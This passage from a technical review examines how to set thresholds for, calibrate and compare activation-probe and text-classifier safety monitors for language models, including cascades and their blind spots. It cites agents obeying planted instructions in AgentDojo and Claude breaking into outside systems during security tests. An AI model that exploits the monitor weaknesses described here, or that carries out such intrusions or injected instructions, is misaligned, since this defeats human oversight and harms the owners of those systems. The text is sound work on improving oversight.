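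The last two columns use thresholds that Alfano and colleagues had fixed on other data. At these thresholds, the probe caught the largest number of harmful requests, but it also flagged 15 of the 750 benign ones, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Kimi K3 flagged one each. Recall at a preset threshold can therefore be misleading without the false-positive rate.

Gao trained a monitor that predicts whether a small Llama model will refuse a request. Training it to maximize partial AUROC up to a 10% false-positive rate (FPR), taking the highest score for each request, lowered its full AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918. But at a threshold locked to keep the FPR below 10%, recall rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and the FPR fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. Gao had already seen the test results and treats this as exploratory. A similar attempt with a 5% limit lowered recall from 71.9% to 57.4%, so training for the low end of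 the curve doesn't reliably improve it.

*Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* reports a smaller reversal. When probes had ten or fewer spam emails to learn from, adding many ordinary emails to the training data affected their detection of spam text messages in two ways. On average, AUROC rose by 0.012, but recall at a 1% FPR fell by about three percentage points.

### The case for AUROC

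AUROC remains the usual headline figure in research on probes, for good reason. Researchers who compare methods before anyone has decided how to use them have no false-positive limit to apply. McDermott and colleagues argue that there is then no reason to value correcting one ranking error over another, which makes AUROC's equal weighting appropriate. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) uses AUROC to measure how well a model's internal states separate different kinds of lies from true statements, which doesn't require a threshold. The paper acknowledges that a deployed lie detector would need a strict limit on false positives.

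AUROC can also be simply interpreted as a probability. Hanley and McNeil showed in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic* that the long-established Wilcoxon test estimates this probability. Partial AUROC has no such simple interpretation, and the researcher has to choose its range. Parodi and colleagues warn that this choice can strongly affect the outcome of a comparison.

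The strongest argument for AUROC is that it uses every test case, whereas recall at a low FPR depends on the scores of a few benign cases. With 1,000 benign cases, the highest-scoring one alone sets the threshold for an FPR of 0.1%, so one mislabelled case could change the result completely.

At an FPR of 1%, however, estimates of AUROC and recall are about equally informative. For the equal monitor, with 40 harmful and 1,000 benign test cases, the standard error is about 0.016 for AUROC and about 9 percentage points for recall. In this model, a change of 0.016 in AUROC goes with a change of almost 9 points in recall, so the AUROC estimate looks more precise only because its scale is compressed. At an FPR of 0.1%, the AUROC estimate is more informative than the recall estimate.

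How well AUROC ranks two monitors therefore depends largely on whether their ROC curves have the same shape. If both have the same s in the normal model, the one with the larger d has the higher AUROC and the higher recall at every false-positive rate. Choosing by AUROC then gives the right monitor and makes better use of the data than choosing by recall at a single false-positive rate. If s differs, the curves cross, and the monitor with the higher AUROC can have the lower recall at a low false-positive rate.

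Both possibilities occur in medical data. Parodi and colleagues compared two genes as markers of ovarian cancer, using 53 tissue samples. Both ROC curves were consistent with the equal-spread shape (s = 1). The difference between the full areas was statistically significant (p = 0.027), but the difference between the partial areas up to 20% FPR was not (p = 0.141). For two tumor markers of a cancer of the lung lining, one curve clearly departed from that shape, and the partial areas gave much stronger evidence of a difference (p < 0.001) than the full areas (p = 0.043).

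Parodi and colleagues recommend testing the shape first and comparing full areas if it fits. This is sensible with plenty of data, but a test on 53 samples could easily miss a difference in shape. Researchers developing monitors often have few harmful cases too, so passing the shape test is weak evidence that choosing by AUROC will give the right monitor for a low FPR.

### Which numbers to print together

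AUROC is useful for judging whether a probe has found a signal, but it is not enough for choosing a monitor that must rarely raise a false alarm. An evaluation should report it with recall at two or three low false-positive rates, including the strictest one that the benign data can support. *LeakBoost* similarly reports recall at low false-positive rates and partial AUROC as its main results, with full AUROC as a supplement. A ROC curve on a logarithmic axis lets readers with a different false-positive limit find the operating point they need.

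Each rate should come with its counts, because readers can judge the uncertainty from "7 of 37" but not from "18.9%" alone. If the researcher fixed a threshold in advance, the evaluation should give the false-positive rate and recall measured at that threshold. Precision is also worth reporting for a low and a high guess at the base rate. Cost-weighted error is worth reporting only if the operator can defend the weights.

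The main results for Zhang and colleagues' falsification probe would be its AUROC of 0.979 on 37 harmful and 295 benign runs, and its 7, 21 and 37 detections at thresholds that flag 1%, 2% and 5% of neutral turns. An operator would also need to know the share of honest runs with at least one false alarm at each threshold.

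## How much benign data a low false-positive claim needs

If a researcher tests a monitor on 100 benign cases and reports a 1% false-positive rate, that rate comes from a single false alarm. One more would have made it 2%, and one fewer would have made it zero. The number of cases needed depends first on what counts as a case.

### Starting from the alarm unit

The 40% that Gao calculated for ten-step tasks is one case of a general formula. If an alarm unit contains n independent chances for a false alarm, each with probability p, then

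unit false-positive rate = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

An operator usually needs to work backwards from the false-alarm rate that users can tolerate to p, the rate the monitor must achieve at each chance for a false alarm. If false alarms are acceptable in 1% of sessions and each session has 100 chances, p can be at most 1 − 0.99^(1/100), or about 0.01%.

In practice, false positives within a session are rarely independent. A benign session about network security may score high at every step, while one about cooking may never do so. In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, agents made a median of 23 scored calls in episodes where they never leaked the secret. If each call had an independent 5% chance of being flagged, about 69% of those episodes would have at least one flag. The actual share was 59%, because flags clustered in the same episodes.

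However false alarms depend on one another, the unit's false-positive rate cannot exceed n·p. With 100 chances at 0.01% each, that limit is 1%, and independence gives 0.995%, so independence is nearly the most cautious assumption at low rates. It can also be far too cautious. If false alarms always occurred together in the same few sessions, a rate of 1% per chance would meet the same 1% target. For the "equal" monitor in the earlier comparison (AUROC 0.95), tightening the rate per chance from 1% to 0.01% cuts recall from 50% to 8%.

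Operators can avoid guessing at the dependence between steps by scoring each benign session by its highest step score. The session raises a false alarm exactly when that score passes the threshold. Gao sets thresholds on these highest scores, so each session counts as one case however many steps it has.

### The smallest sample that can support a claim

Suppose an operator wants to be 95% confident that a monitor flags at most 1% of benign sessions. The operator scores m benign sessions not used in training, sets the threshold at the highest score, and flags only sessions that score above it.

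The threshold is too low only if none of the m sessions came from the top 1% of all benign sessions by score. Each session has a 99% chance of falling outside the top 1%, so all m do with probability 0.99^m. For 95% confidence, this must be at most 5%. In general, for a target rate α and an accepted chance of failure δ,

m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α).

| Target false-positive rate | Benign units for 95% confidence | Benign units for 99% confidence |
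|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.05% | 5,990 | 9,209 |

At 95% confidence and low rates, the minimum sample size is about 3 divided by the target rate. Solving the formula for α gives the lowest rate a sample can support, 1 − δ^(1/m). Deng (2026), in *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection*, applies this to camera inspection for defects in manufactured parts. With 150 images of defect-free parts, the lowest rate supportable at 95% confidence is 1.98%, and a 1% claim has at most 78% confidence.

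Counting false positives by session takes about as much text as counting them by step. Certifying a false-positive rate of at most 1% of sessions takes 299 sessions, or 29,900 steps if each session has 100 steps. Certifying a rate of at most 0.01% of steps takes 29,956 steps, all of which would have to be independent.

The minimum sample gives a valid threshold but a very strict one. On average, the highest of 299 benign scores lets through only 0.33% of new benign sessions, so the monitor misses harmful cases that a threshold at exactly 1% would catch. A larger sample allows a lower threshold. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, turned this into a general rule for classifiers. The operator sorts the m benign scores and sets the threshold at the r-th highest. That threshold is too low only if fewer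 than r of the scores came from the top α, which has probability

Σ C(m, j)·αʲ·(1 − α)^(m−j), summed over j from 0 to r − 1,

where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases from m. The operator uses the largest r for which this probability is at most δ. With r = 1, it reduces to (1 − α)^m. The rule makes no assumption about the shape of the score distribution.

The table applies the rule to a 1% target at 95% confidence. The last column gives the equal monitor's recall at the average rate in the previous column.

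| Benign units | Rank of the threshold score | Average true false-positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 1st | 0.33% | 35% |
| 1,000 | 5th | 0.50% | 40% |
| 10,000 | 84th | 0.84% | 47% |
| Unlimited | – | 1% | 50% |

A common shortcut is to pick the threshold that exactly 1% of the benign calibration cases exceed. This leaves no margin for sampling error. Tong and colleagues simulated this method 1,000 times with a 5% target and about 500 benign cases each time, and only about half of the resulting thresholds had a true false-positive rate below 5%. Choosing the threshold by cross-validation did no better.

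Small calibration sets also make recall unstable. Deng calibrated one detector three times, each time using 150 calibration images from a different random split. The AUROC varied by about 0.006, but recall on the same type of defect ranged from 45.5% to 87.9%.

### What a few alarms, or none, can show

The same arithmetic applies to testing a threshold that was fixed in advance. If the monitor's true false-positive rate is f, the probability that it raises no alarms in N independent benign cases is (1 − f)^N. That probability is below 5% when f is above about 3/N. At 95% confidence, zero alarms in 100 cases therefore rules out rates above 3%, and zero in 299 rules out rates above 1%.

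Gao reports a monitor with no false alarms in 75 cases, but still gives an upper limit of 4.8% on the false-positive rate. This is higher than the 4% given by 3/N because Gao uses a two-sided 95% interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end.

Confidence intervals are wide relative to the measured rate when a monitor raises only a few false alarms. In the comparison of cyber monitors by Alfano and colleagues, two of the text monitors each flagged 1 of 750 benign requests (0.13%). The 95% interval runs from 0.003% to 0.74%, so the true rate could be more than five times the measured one. The Iris Cyber Probe flagged 15 (2.0%), with an interval from 1.1% to 3.3%. The intervals don't overlap, so the test shows that the probe has a higher false-positive rate than those two monitors at their preset thresholds. But 750 requests are too few to show whether either text monitor meets a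 0.1% target.

Measuring a false-positive rate accurately takes far more benign data than ruling out a higher rate. The relative uncertainty depends mainly on the number of false alarms. With about 100 false alarms, the 95% interval extends roughly 20% either side of the estimate. Getting that many takes about 10,000 benign cases at a rate of 1%, and 200,000 at 0.05%.

### Tied scores and repeated rows

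Tong and colleagues' rule assumes that the alarm sounds only when a score is above the threshold. If the alarm also sounds when a score equals the threshold, the case that set the threshold will trigger it, as will every other case with the same score. Gao found this mistake in an early version of the audit code, but correcting it changed no decisions.

With the strict rule, ties cannot raise the false-positive rate above the guarantee, but they can make a monitor useless. *Telling FIBS* includes a monitor in which Nemotron-3 Ultra scores its own steps, up to a maximum of 100. It gives 1.03% of its benign steps a score of 100. A threshold of 99 would flag at least that many, which exceeds a false-positive limit of 1%. The threshold must therefore be 100, and since no score is higher, the monitor never flags anything. Ties are especially common when a language model is asked for a round number.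 A probe's scores rarely tie unless the operator rounds them before storing them.

The formula for m applies to independent units, so repeated rows make the sample look larger than it is. Suppose a dataset's 300 benign rows are ten steps from each of 30 sessions, and the steps in a session score nearly alike. The effective sample is 30, which supports a claim that the false-positive rate is below 9.5%, rather than below 1%. Near-copies of one prompt template have the same effect.

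Requests can also repeat across datasets. In a published dataset on refusals, Gao found that 207 of the 969 distinct test requests also appeared in the training data, including 52 in the part reserved for setting thresholds. Removing the repeats changed little in this case. At a threshold meant to give a 5% false-positive rate, the actual rate stayed at 1.8% and recall fell from 71.9% to 70.7%.

### Harmful cases mislabelled as benign

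At a target of 1% or less, the threshold depends on the highest-scoring benign cases, and these are also where harmful cases with the wrong label tend to be. If a share c of the "benign" set is really harmful, then

apparent false-positive rate = (1 − c)·FPR + c·recall,

provided that the mislabelled cases resemble the harmful ones the monitor should catch. An operator who sets the apparent rate to α therefore cannot have a recall above α/c. With a target of 0.05% and 0.5% of the labels wrong, recall is at most 10%, however good the monitor is. A perfect monitor would suffer most, because its highest-scoring "benign" cases would all be mislabelled harmful ones.

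Yao, Rava and colleagues (2021), in *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision*, work through an example with normally distributed scores. Benign scores have mean 0, harmful scores have mean 2, both have standard deviation 1, and 15% of the supposedly benign cases are harmful. Setting the threshold so that 5% of this mixed set exceeds it puts it at 2.52, which flags only 0.6% of truly benign cases and 30% of harmful ones. With correct labels, the threshold would be 1.64 and recall 64%. The false-positive rate is still below 5%, so an operator who checks only false alarms would not notice that recall has fallen by more than half.

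Labeling errors also affect tests of a finished monitor. If 0.1% of the test cases labeled benign are actually harmful, a monitor that makes no mistakes appears to have a false-positive rate of 0.1% and fails a 0.05% target. Researchers should therefore recheck the labels of the highest-scoring benign cases. But reviewers who know which cases raised an alarm may also relabel or drop hard negatives, which would make the monitor look better than it is. Mixing in low-scoring cases and hiding the scores reduces that risk.

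Labeling errors chosen by an attacker can do much more damage than random ones. Shire and Kim replaced 1% of 1,000 stored benign prompts with the highest-scoring harmful prompts. When they reset the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate on that set, the monitor flagged 0.6% to 1.7% of harmful prompts.

Yao and colleagues also propose a correction. Let m₀ be the share of the "benign" set that is truly benign, and m₁ the share of the "harmful" set that is. At any threshold, the apparent false-positive rate exceeds the true one by

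(1 − m₀)/(m₀ − m₁) × (flagged share of the "harmful" set − flagged share of the "benign" set).

In their example, m₀ is 0.85. If m₁ is 0.15, the monitor flags 25.7% of the "harmful" set and 5.0% of the "benign" set. The formula gives an excess of 4.4 percentage points, and subtracting this from 5.0% gives the true false-positive rate of 0.6%. The operator can then lower the threshold until the corrected rate reaches the target.

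However, m₀ and m₁ are unknown. Yao and colleagues found that even unbiased estimates of them do not keep the false-positive rate under the target with high probability. Their method needs someone to supply values that understate the amount of mislabelling. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) estimates that amount from the data instead, but its guarantee is asymptotic (it holds in the limit of unlimited data), so it offers little reassurance when a few cases determine the threshold.

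The formula also implies that imperfect labels matter little when c is well below the target false-positive rate. If one conversation in 10,000 in live traffic is harmful, treating all the traffic as benign gives c = 0.01%. The harmful conversations then add at most 0.01 percentage points to the apparent false-positive rate, which is tolerable at a target of 1% or 0.1%, but not at 0.01%. A collection of security questions that contains a few real attacks is a riskier benign set than unlabelled ordinary traffic.

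### Guarantees and the assumption they share

Risk control methods choose a threshold that keeps an error rate under a stated limit. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) applies them to monitors that score an answer repeatedly while a model writes it, and compares two kinds of guarantee. A harmless answer counts as one false alarm if any step triggers the monitor, so false alarms are counted per answer.

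One is a guarantee on average. Across all the calibration sets that the operator might have collected, the mean false-positive rate is at most α. With n benign answers, the operator chooses the most sensitive threshold that satisfies

n/(n + 1) × measured false-positive rate + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α.

Even with no measured false alarms, this requires 1/(n + 1) to be at most α. A 1% target therefore needs at least 99 benign answers, compared with 299 under the earlier rule. The guarantee is weaker, however, because it holds on average over many thresholds, and an operator deploys only one. If the threshold is the highest of 99 benign scores, there is a 37% chance (0.99⁹⁹) that its true false-positive rate exceeds 1%.

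The alternative limits the chance of that happening by requiring the true false-positive rate to be at most α for all but a share δ of possible calibration sets. The rule of Tong and colleagues provides the same guarantee. Schirmer and colleagues compute an upper confidence limit for each candidate threshold and keep the most sensitive threshold whose limit is below α. This guarantee needs more data and usually gives lower recall, but it is the better choice when the operator will calibrate once and keep the resulting threshold.

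In tests on mathematical answers and on conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful replies, both methods kept false alarms within their limits. A more complex competing method, which learns how scores develop at each step, exceeded its limit in one setting at targets of 5% and 10%. These monitors used scores from separate models or the model's own word probabilities, not activations, but the method accepts any score. The tests provide little evidence about very low rates. In one experiment, for example, the targets ranged from 5% to 50%.

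Schirmer and colleagues' method can also limit missed detections instead of false alarms. The operator then can't control the false-alarm rate separately, because a single threshold determines both rates.

All of these guarantees assume that the calibration cases and the deployment cases come from the same source. The guarantee on average requires the two to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would make no statistical difference. The high-probability guarantee also requires the calibration units to be independent, as Gao points out. Collecting more data from the wrong source does not satisfy either condition. An operator with 100,000 benign questions from a public chatbot can measure the false-positive rate on that chatbot's users very precisely and still not know the rate for programmers.

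Reusing the monitor's training data to set its threshold can break the assumption. The leak probe in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* was meant to flag about 5% of harmless episodes. With a threshold set on its own training episodes, it flagged 29% of harmless test episodes, probably because a probe separates its training episodes better than new ones. Updating the monitored model can also break the assumption.

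### Gao's audit of four monitors

Gao applied the order-statistic rule to probes in four settings, using false-positive budgets of 5% and 10% in each, at 95% confidence. The first setting uses the high-stakes inputs from McKenzie and colleagues. In the second, the probe predicts whether a small Llama model will refuse a request.

The other two settings involve agents that use tools. In AgentDojo, a test suite for attacks on agents, a tool returns text with a planted instruction, and the monitor predicts whether the agent will carry it out. Gao ran each case ten times and counted a false alarm if any harmless run triggered the monitor. In ST-WebAgentBench, the monitor predicts whether an agent will fail a task in a web browser.

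| Setting and monitor | Benign calibration units | AUROC | FPR and recall at the 5% budget | FPR and recall at the 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes inputs | 69 | 0.945 | 1.0%, 50.0% | 2.0%, 64.6% |
| Refusals | 372 | 0.934 | 1.8%, 71.9% | 8.7%, 77.8% |
| AgentDojo, last token | 100 | 0.803 | 0%, 5.3% | 18.7%, 52.6% |
| AgentDojo, mean of all tokens | 100 | 0.922 | 0%, 0% | 0%, 10.5% |
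| ST-WebAgentBench | 23 | 0.874 | no threshold | no threshold |

On high-stakes inputs, the monitor's false-positive rate was well below its budget. With 69 calibration cases, the only threshold allowed for a 5% false-positive rate was the highest benign score, which new benign cases should exceed about 1.4% of the time. More calibration data would have allowed a lower threshold and higher recall. On refusals, the sample was large enough for the false-positive rate to come closer to the budget. Without the safety margin, the 10% threshold would have raised recall to 81%, but the false-positive rate would have been 11.4%.

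On AgentDojo, the monitor that averages over all tokens had the highest AUROC of any monitor Gao tried, but at a 5% false-positive budget it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the attack. (AUROC was computed on single runs and recall on sets of ten runs.) It missed them because harmful runs did not score above the highest-scoring harmless ones. The amount of calibration data was not the problem, since 100 cases are enough to certify a 5% false-positive rate.

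The last-token monitor failed at the 10% budget in a different way. Its threshold was the fifth-highest of 100 benign scores, so about 5% of new benign cases should have exceeded it. Instead, 14 of 75 did, and a combined monitor that also used the text flagged 15 of 75 (20.0%). If the calibration and test cases came from the same distribution, the last-token monitor would have only a 0.17% chance of flagging 14 or more. Gao concludes that the two sets differed, even though both came from the same test suite and the model, probe and threshold had not changed. Different user tasks apparently account for the shift.

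ST-WebAgentBench had 23 independent benign task templates for calibration, but 29 are needed to claim a false-positive rate of at most 10%, and 59 to claim at most 5%. When there are too few templates, Gao's procedure abstains by setting the threshold to infinity. The monitor therefore raised no false alarms, but Gao does not report this as a false-positive rate of zero.

The unit for counting alarms also mattered. When Gao counted only the first run of each AgentDojo case and set new thresholds, a monitor that reads the text caught 5 of 14 attacks at the 5% false-positive budget. With ten runs per case, it caught 2 of 38. Each extra harmless run is another chance for a high score, which raises the threshold. The two counts also cover different cases, which may explain part of the difference.

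The audit has several limits, most of which Gao states. AgentDojo supplied 38 successful attacks, two short of the minimum Gao had set beforehand, so Gao labels the result as having insufficient support. Those 38 attacks are still enough to show that the monitor that caught none has low recall, since the 95% interval ends at about 9%. They are too few to distinguish a monitor that caught one attack from a monitor that caught two. Both agent settings used a single layer of one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with one kind of attack in AgentDojo and one business application in ST-WebAgentBench. Gao had already seen earlier results for the other two settings. The four settings are not a random sample, so they cannot show how often activation monitors fail.

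A guarantee on the overall false-positive rate also doesn't carry over to each group. Both of the text monitor's false alarms at the 5% limit came from Slack tasks, where its false-positive rate was 14.3%, compared with 2.7% overall. An operator who wants a guarantee for each group needs enough benign data from each. Certifying a 1% false-positive rate in 20 languages, with 95% confidence for each language separately, takes 299 benign units per language, or 5,980 in total. Being 95% confident that all 20 languages meet the target at once takes 597 per language, or 11,940 in total, using a simple correction for making 20 claims.

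## Whether the monitor alone must meet the false-positive target

If a probe's alarms only trigger a second check, the false-positive target applies to the final decision, and the probe must flag nearly all the harmful cases. Anthropic compares this to escalating a request to a manager instead of declining it. The opposing view is that a probe should be accurate enough to act alone, because a second check takes time and computation.

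### One threshold that escalates

In their system for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Cunningham and colleagues put a single threshold on the probe:

1. The probe scores the exchange continuously while the model writes its answer.
2. If the score never passes the threshold, the answer goes out and no other classifier reads it.
3. If the score passes the threshold, a text classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, reads the exchange.
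4. The system adds 0.55 times the probe's score to 0.45 times the classifier's (both before the sigmoid) and refuses if the total is too high.

Because of the fourth step, the text classifier can overrule the probe only by a clear margin. If the system refused totals above 0 and the probe's score was 2, the classifier's score would have to be below about −2.4 for the system to release the exchange. Cunningham and colleagues combine the scores because the errors of the probe and the text classifier are more independent than those of two text classifiers.

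The shadow deployment described earlier ran from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the text classifier, and the full system would have refused 0.05% of all traffic.

If the second classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the first stage uses c, and a share e of exchanges moves on to the second, the average compute per exchange is c + e. An earlier version used a text classifier about a third as large for the first stage and escalated about 10% of traffic, so it averaged about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43. A probe uses almost no compute, so the average is roughly the share escalated, 0.055, or about an eighth as much. Cunningham and colleagues report the same eightfold reduction. Compared with their baseline, a single classifier that reads every exchange, the reduction was about fortyfold, partly because the newer text classifier itself used less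 compute.

| System | Relative computing cost | Live queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Single classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small text classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a text classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The probe reduced computation, but the system that used it refused slightly more often than the two earlier systems. The systems guarded different Claude models, so small differences in refusal rates may come from differences in traffic. In attack tests, testers found the fewest serious weaknesses per attempt in the system with the probe.

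Cunningham and colleagues calibrated the first two systems to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public chatbot dataset. For the cascade of two text classifiers, they calibrated only the second this way, as if it worked alone. They set the first classifier's threshold low enough to escalate the vast majority of recorded attacks.

### What a second stage can and cannot repair

If a system flags only cases that pass both stages, its error rates are products:

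cascade FPR = (share of benign cases escalated) × (share of those that the second stage flags)

cascade recall = (share of harmful cases escalated) × (share of those that the second stage flags).

For example, the "equal" monitor from the earlier comparison, which has an AUROC of 0.95, catches 17% of harmful cases when used alone at a false-positive rate of 0.05%. As the first stage of a cascade, it can run at a false-positive rate of 5%, where it escalates 75% of harmful cases. If the second stage then flags 90% of the harmful cases it receives and 1% of the benign ones, the cascade catches 67.5% of harmful cases at the same overall false-positive rate of 0.05%.

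That 1% must be measured on escalated benign cases, which are the ones that most resemble attacks. A classifier that flags 1% of all benign traffic might flag 10% of these, and the cascade's false-positive rate would then be 0.5%. But the cascade's rate could never exceed 1%, because the cascade flags only cases that the second stage would also flag on its own. Calibrating the second stage as if it worked alone is therefore cautious.

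The second stage cannot recover harmful cases that the probe misses. The probe fails to escalate 25% of them, so even a perfect second-stage classifier would leave the cascade's recall at 75%. In Cunningham and colleagues' system, an exchange that scores low at first can still pass the threshold later in the answer, but if it never does, the cascade misses it.

A first stage therefore needs strong evidence about harmful cases, which are scarce. An operator who wants 95% confidence that a probe escalates at least 99% of attacks needs to test it on 299 independent attacks with none missed, by the same arithmetic that gave 299 benign cases for a 1% false-positive claim. Auditing the exchanges that the probe didn't escalate is a weak substitute. If 100 exchanges in a million are harmful and the probe misses 25 of them, a random sample of 10,000 unescalated exchanges will contain about 0.25 missed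 cases on average.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a loss of this kind in a search that didn't involve probes. The company was looking for cases in which Claude had broken into real outside systems during security tests. It first selected about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have had internet access, and found three incidents. The selection had left out a group of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic found those transcripts only later, while gathering material for METR, which evaluates AI models. It then scanned 481 million transcripts for signs such as public network addresses and passed 9.2 million of them (1.9%) to Claude for review.

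Longer cascades lose more harmful cases because each stage can miss some. The monitoring system in OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) starts with activation probes, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally a human response. If each of the four automated stages passed on 95% of the harmful cases it received, 81% would reach a person.

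### When a refusal rate limits the false-positive rate

The 0.05% that Cunningham and colleagues measured is a share of all queries, not of benign ones, and they did not label the traffic. If p is the share of queries that are harmful, then

refusal rate = p·recall + (1 − p)·FPR.

Recall must be between 0 and 1, so the false-positive rate must lie between

(refusal rate − p) / (1 − p) and refusal rate / (1 − p),

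or between zero and the upper limit if the lower one is negative.

If one query in 10,000 is harmful, a refusal rate of 0.05% means a false-positive rate between 0.04% and 0.05%, so the refusal rate is a good substitute for the false-positive rate. If one query in 2,000 is harmful, the same refusal rate means the false-positive rate could be anything from zero to 0.05%, because every refusal might be correct. On traffic with many attacks, the refusal rate barely narrows down the false-positive rate. For example, if 10% of queries were attacks and the system refused 9% of all queries, the false-positive rate could be anything from zero to 10%.

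Even a tight limit applies only to the average over all users. If 1% of exchanges were about biology and all 500 refusals per million fell among them, 5% of those exchanges would be refused. Refusals are likely to be somewhat concentrated in this way, since Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged benign scientific requests more often than their text classifiers did.

Testing without blocking also makes the rate easier to interpret, because once a system refuses queries, some users will rephrase and try again, and each further refusal adds to the rate.

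### Two thresholds, with the uncertain middle sent on

Kramár and colleagues give the probe a second, higher threshold in their cascade for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The cascade treats each request in one of three ways:

- If the probe's score is at or below the lower threshold, the request passes.
- If the score is at or above the upper threshold, the cascade flags the request without a further check.
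- If the score lies between the two, a Gemini model reads the request and decides.

The false-positive rate is now a sum:

cascade FPR = (share of benign cases above the upper threshold) + (share in the middle) × (share of those that the language model flags).

No second classifier can reduce the first term, so here the probe must meet part of the target alone. An operator who allows 0.01% for that term needs about 30,000 independent benign cases to calibrate the upper threshold with 95% confidence. The upper threshold saves little computation on live traffic, because few requests are blatant attacks. However, it lets the system stop those attacks at once, and it prevents the language model from wrongly clearing a request that the probe has correctly scored above the threshold.

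Kramár and colleagues found that a cascade which deferred about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower weighted error than the probe alone (2.64%) or Flash alone (2.04%). The weights, described earlier, count false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily. A cascade could beat Flash alone with roughly one fiftieth of Flash's compute. Beyond the best deferral rate, sending more cases to Flash increased the error. A cascade can do better than either model alone because the two make different mistakes. The probe missed 2.4% of known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past safeguards) and Flash missed 8.7%, but on attacks spread over several turns the probe missed 26% and Flash 14%.

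The evidence that the cascade is more accurate is weak. Most of the points that Kramár and colleagues compare have overlapping error bars. They also traced the curve by varying thresholds on the test data, which makes its lowest point look somewhat better than it would on new data. They consider this harmless because they varied only one parameter, but the improvement in accuracy is so small that even a slight bias could matter. The reduction in computation is much larger and less likely to be due to chance.

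A low weighted error also doesn't show that a cascade meets a strict false-positive target. On short, harmless coding prompts, the probe alone flagged 0.7% and Flash alone flagged 0.3%, both far above the 0.05% that Cunningham and colleagues measured on their own traffic.

### The case for a probe that acts alone

A second stage takes time because another model has to read the exchange. Either the user waits, or the answer continues during the check, in which case an AI agent may run a harmful command before the check finishes. Running the second stage also costs more as the probe escalates a larger share of traffic. The cost is small at 5.5%, but a company that sells security tools might find that half of its customers' requests look suspicious to the probe.

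Alfano and colleagues measured how much continuous monitoring with a probe slows a model when each token is held until the probe has scored it. They served the monitored model on four graphics processors (GPUs) to 64 simultaneous users. When the probe shared one of these GPUs, total output fell by 4.8% and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe a fifth GPU cut the loss of output to 0.6%, but output per GPU was then about 20% lower than without the probe, so sharing a GPU used the hardware more efficiently.

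Three papers report probes or similar monitors that seem accurate enough to need no second stage:

- Alfano and colleagues' Iris Cyber Probe detected 93.1% of harmful chunks, compared with 72.7% for the language model Kimi K3. They had set both thresholds to flag at most 5% of benign validation sessions.
- *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) gives false-positive rates as low as 0.01% on benign answers, pooled over several datasets.
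- *GAVEL* (2026) describes a monitor that applies explicit rules to simpler elements detected in the activations. It had almost no false positives on difficult benign conversations, while moderation tools such as Llama Guard missed many harmful ones.

Each result depends on the choice of benign cases. The Iris probe flagged 5.4% of the benign sessions in a new test set, and each flag would mean an interruption. Those sessions were deliberately difficult, and it flagged far fewer ordinary ones. SingProbe's 0.01% false-positive rate comes from a version built on DeepSeek-V4-Flash and tested only on benign answers. On datasets that include unsafe answers, the best version of SingProbe had an average F1 score of 0.87, which is what a monitor with 87% precision and 87% recall would score, so its errors there were fairly common.

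### A fair comparison with text classifiers

A comparison between a probe and a text classifier is fair if both have the same information, produce their results at the same time, and have their thresholds set on the same benign data. Alfano and colleagues' comparison meets the third condition, because they calibrated every monitor on the same validation sessions. It nearly meets the second. Kimi K3 read each completed chunk along with the preceding text, and the probe's score for a chunk was its highest token score, so neither result was available until the chunk ended. In live use, the probe could have raised an alarm sooner, and Kimi K3 would not have had the chunk boundaries.

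The probe had much more information than Kimi K3. It was trained on about a million labelled chunks from the same sources as the test data. Kimi K3 was given a written policy and one call per chunk, with no training on those labels. The gap of 20 percentage points shows that a probe trained for the task outperformed a general-purpose model given instructions. To show that activations are better than text, Alfano and colleagues would have to compare the probe with a text classifier trained on the same chunks.

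The ranking also changed with the data. With thresholds from the 5% setting, the Iris probe flagged 18 of 3,217 benign coding sessions and Kimi K3 flagged one. This comparison is also flawed, because the probe scored every token as it arrived while Kimi K3 judged whole sessions.

Cunningham and colleagues compared a probe with text classifiers on more equal terms. They trained the probe on about a quarter of the exchanges available for training the text classifiers, though with labels from a larger classifier, and calibrated all of them to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. About 1.4% of recorded attacks succeeded against the probe, fewer than against the smaller text classifier and slightly more than against the one built on Haiku 4.5. Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier gave the best result, although they chose the weights for each combination on the same attacks. With similar training,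 the probe was about as accurate as a small text classifier and needed much less compute, which supports using it as a first stage more than using it alone.

### When another classifier supplies the labels

Even on equal terms, a comparison depends on accurate labels, which often come from another classifier. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduced one example, self-assessment, for Anthropic's Claude models. After each answer, the system appends a short hidden instruction for Claude to assess the conversation. Claude states whether the request was potentially harmful, the kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it, and whether Claude refused.

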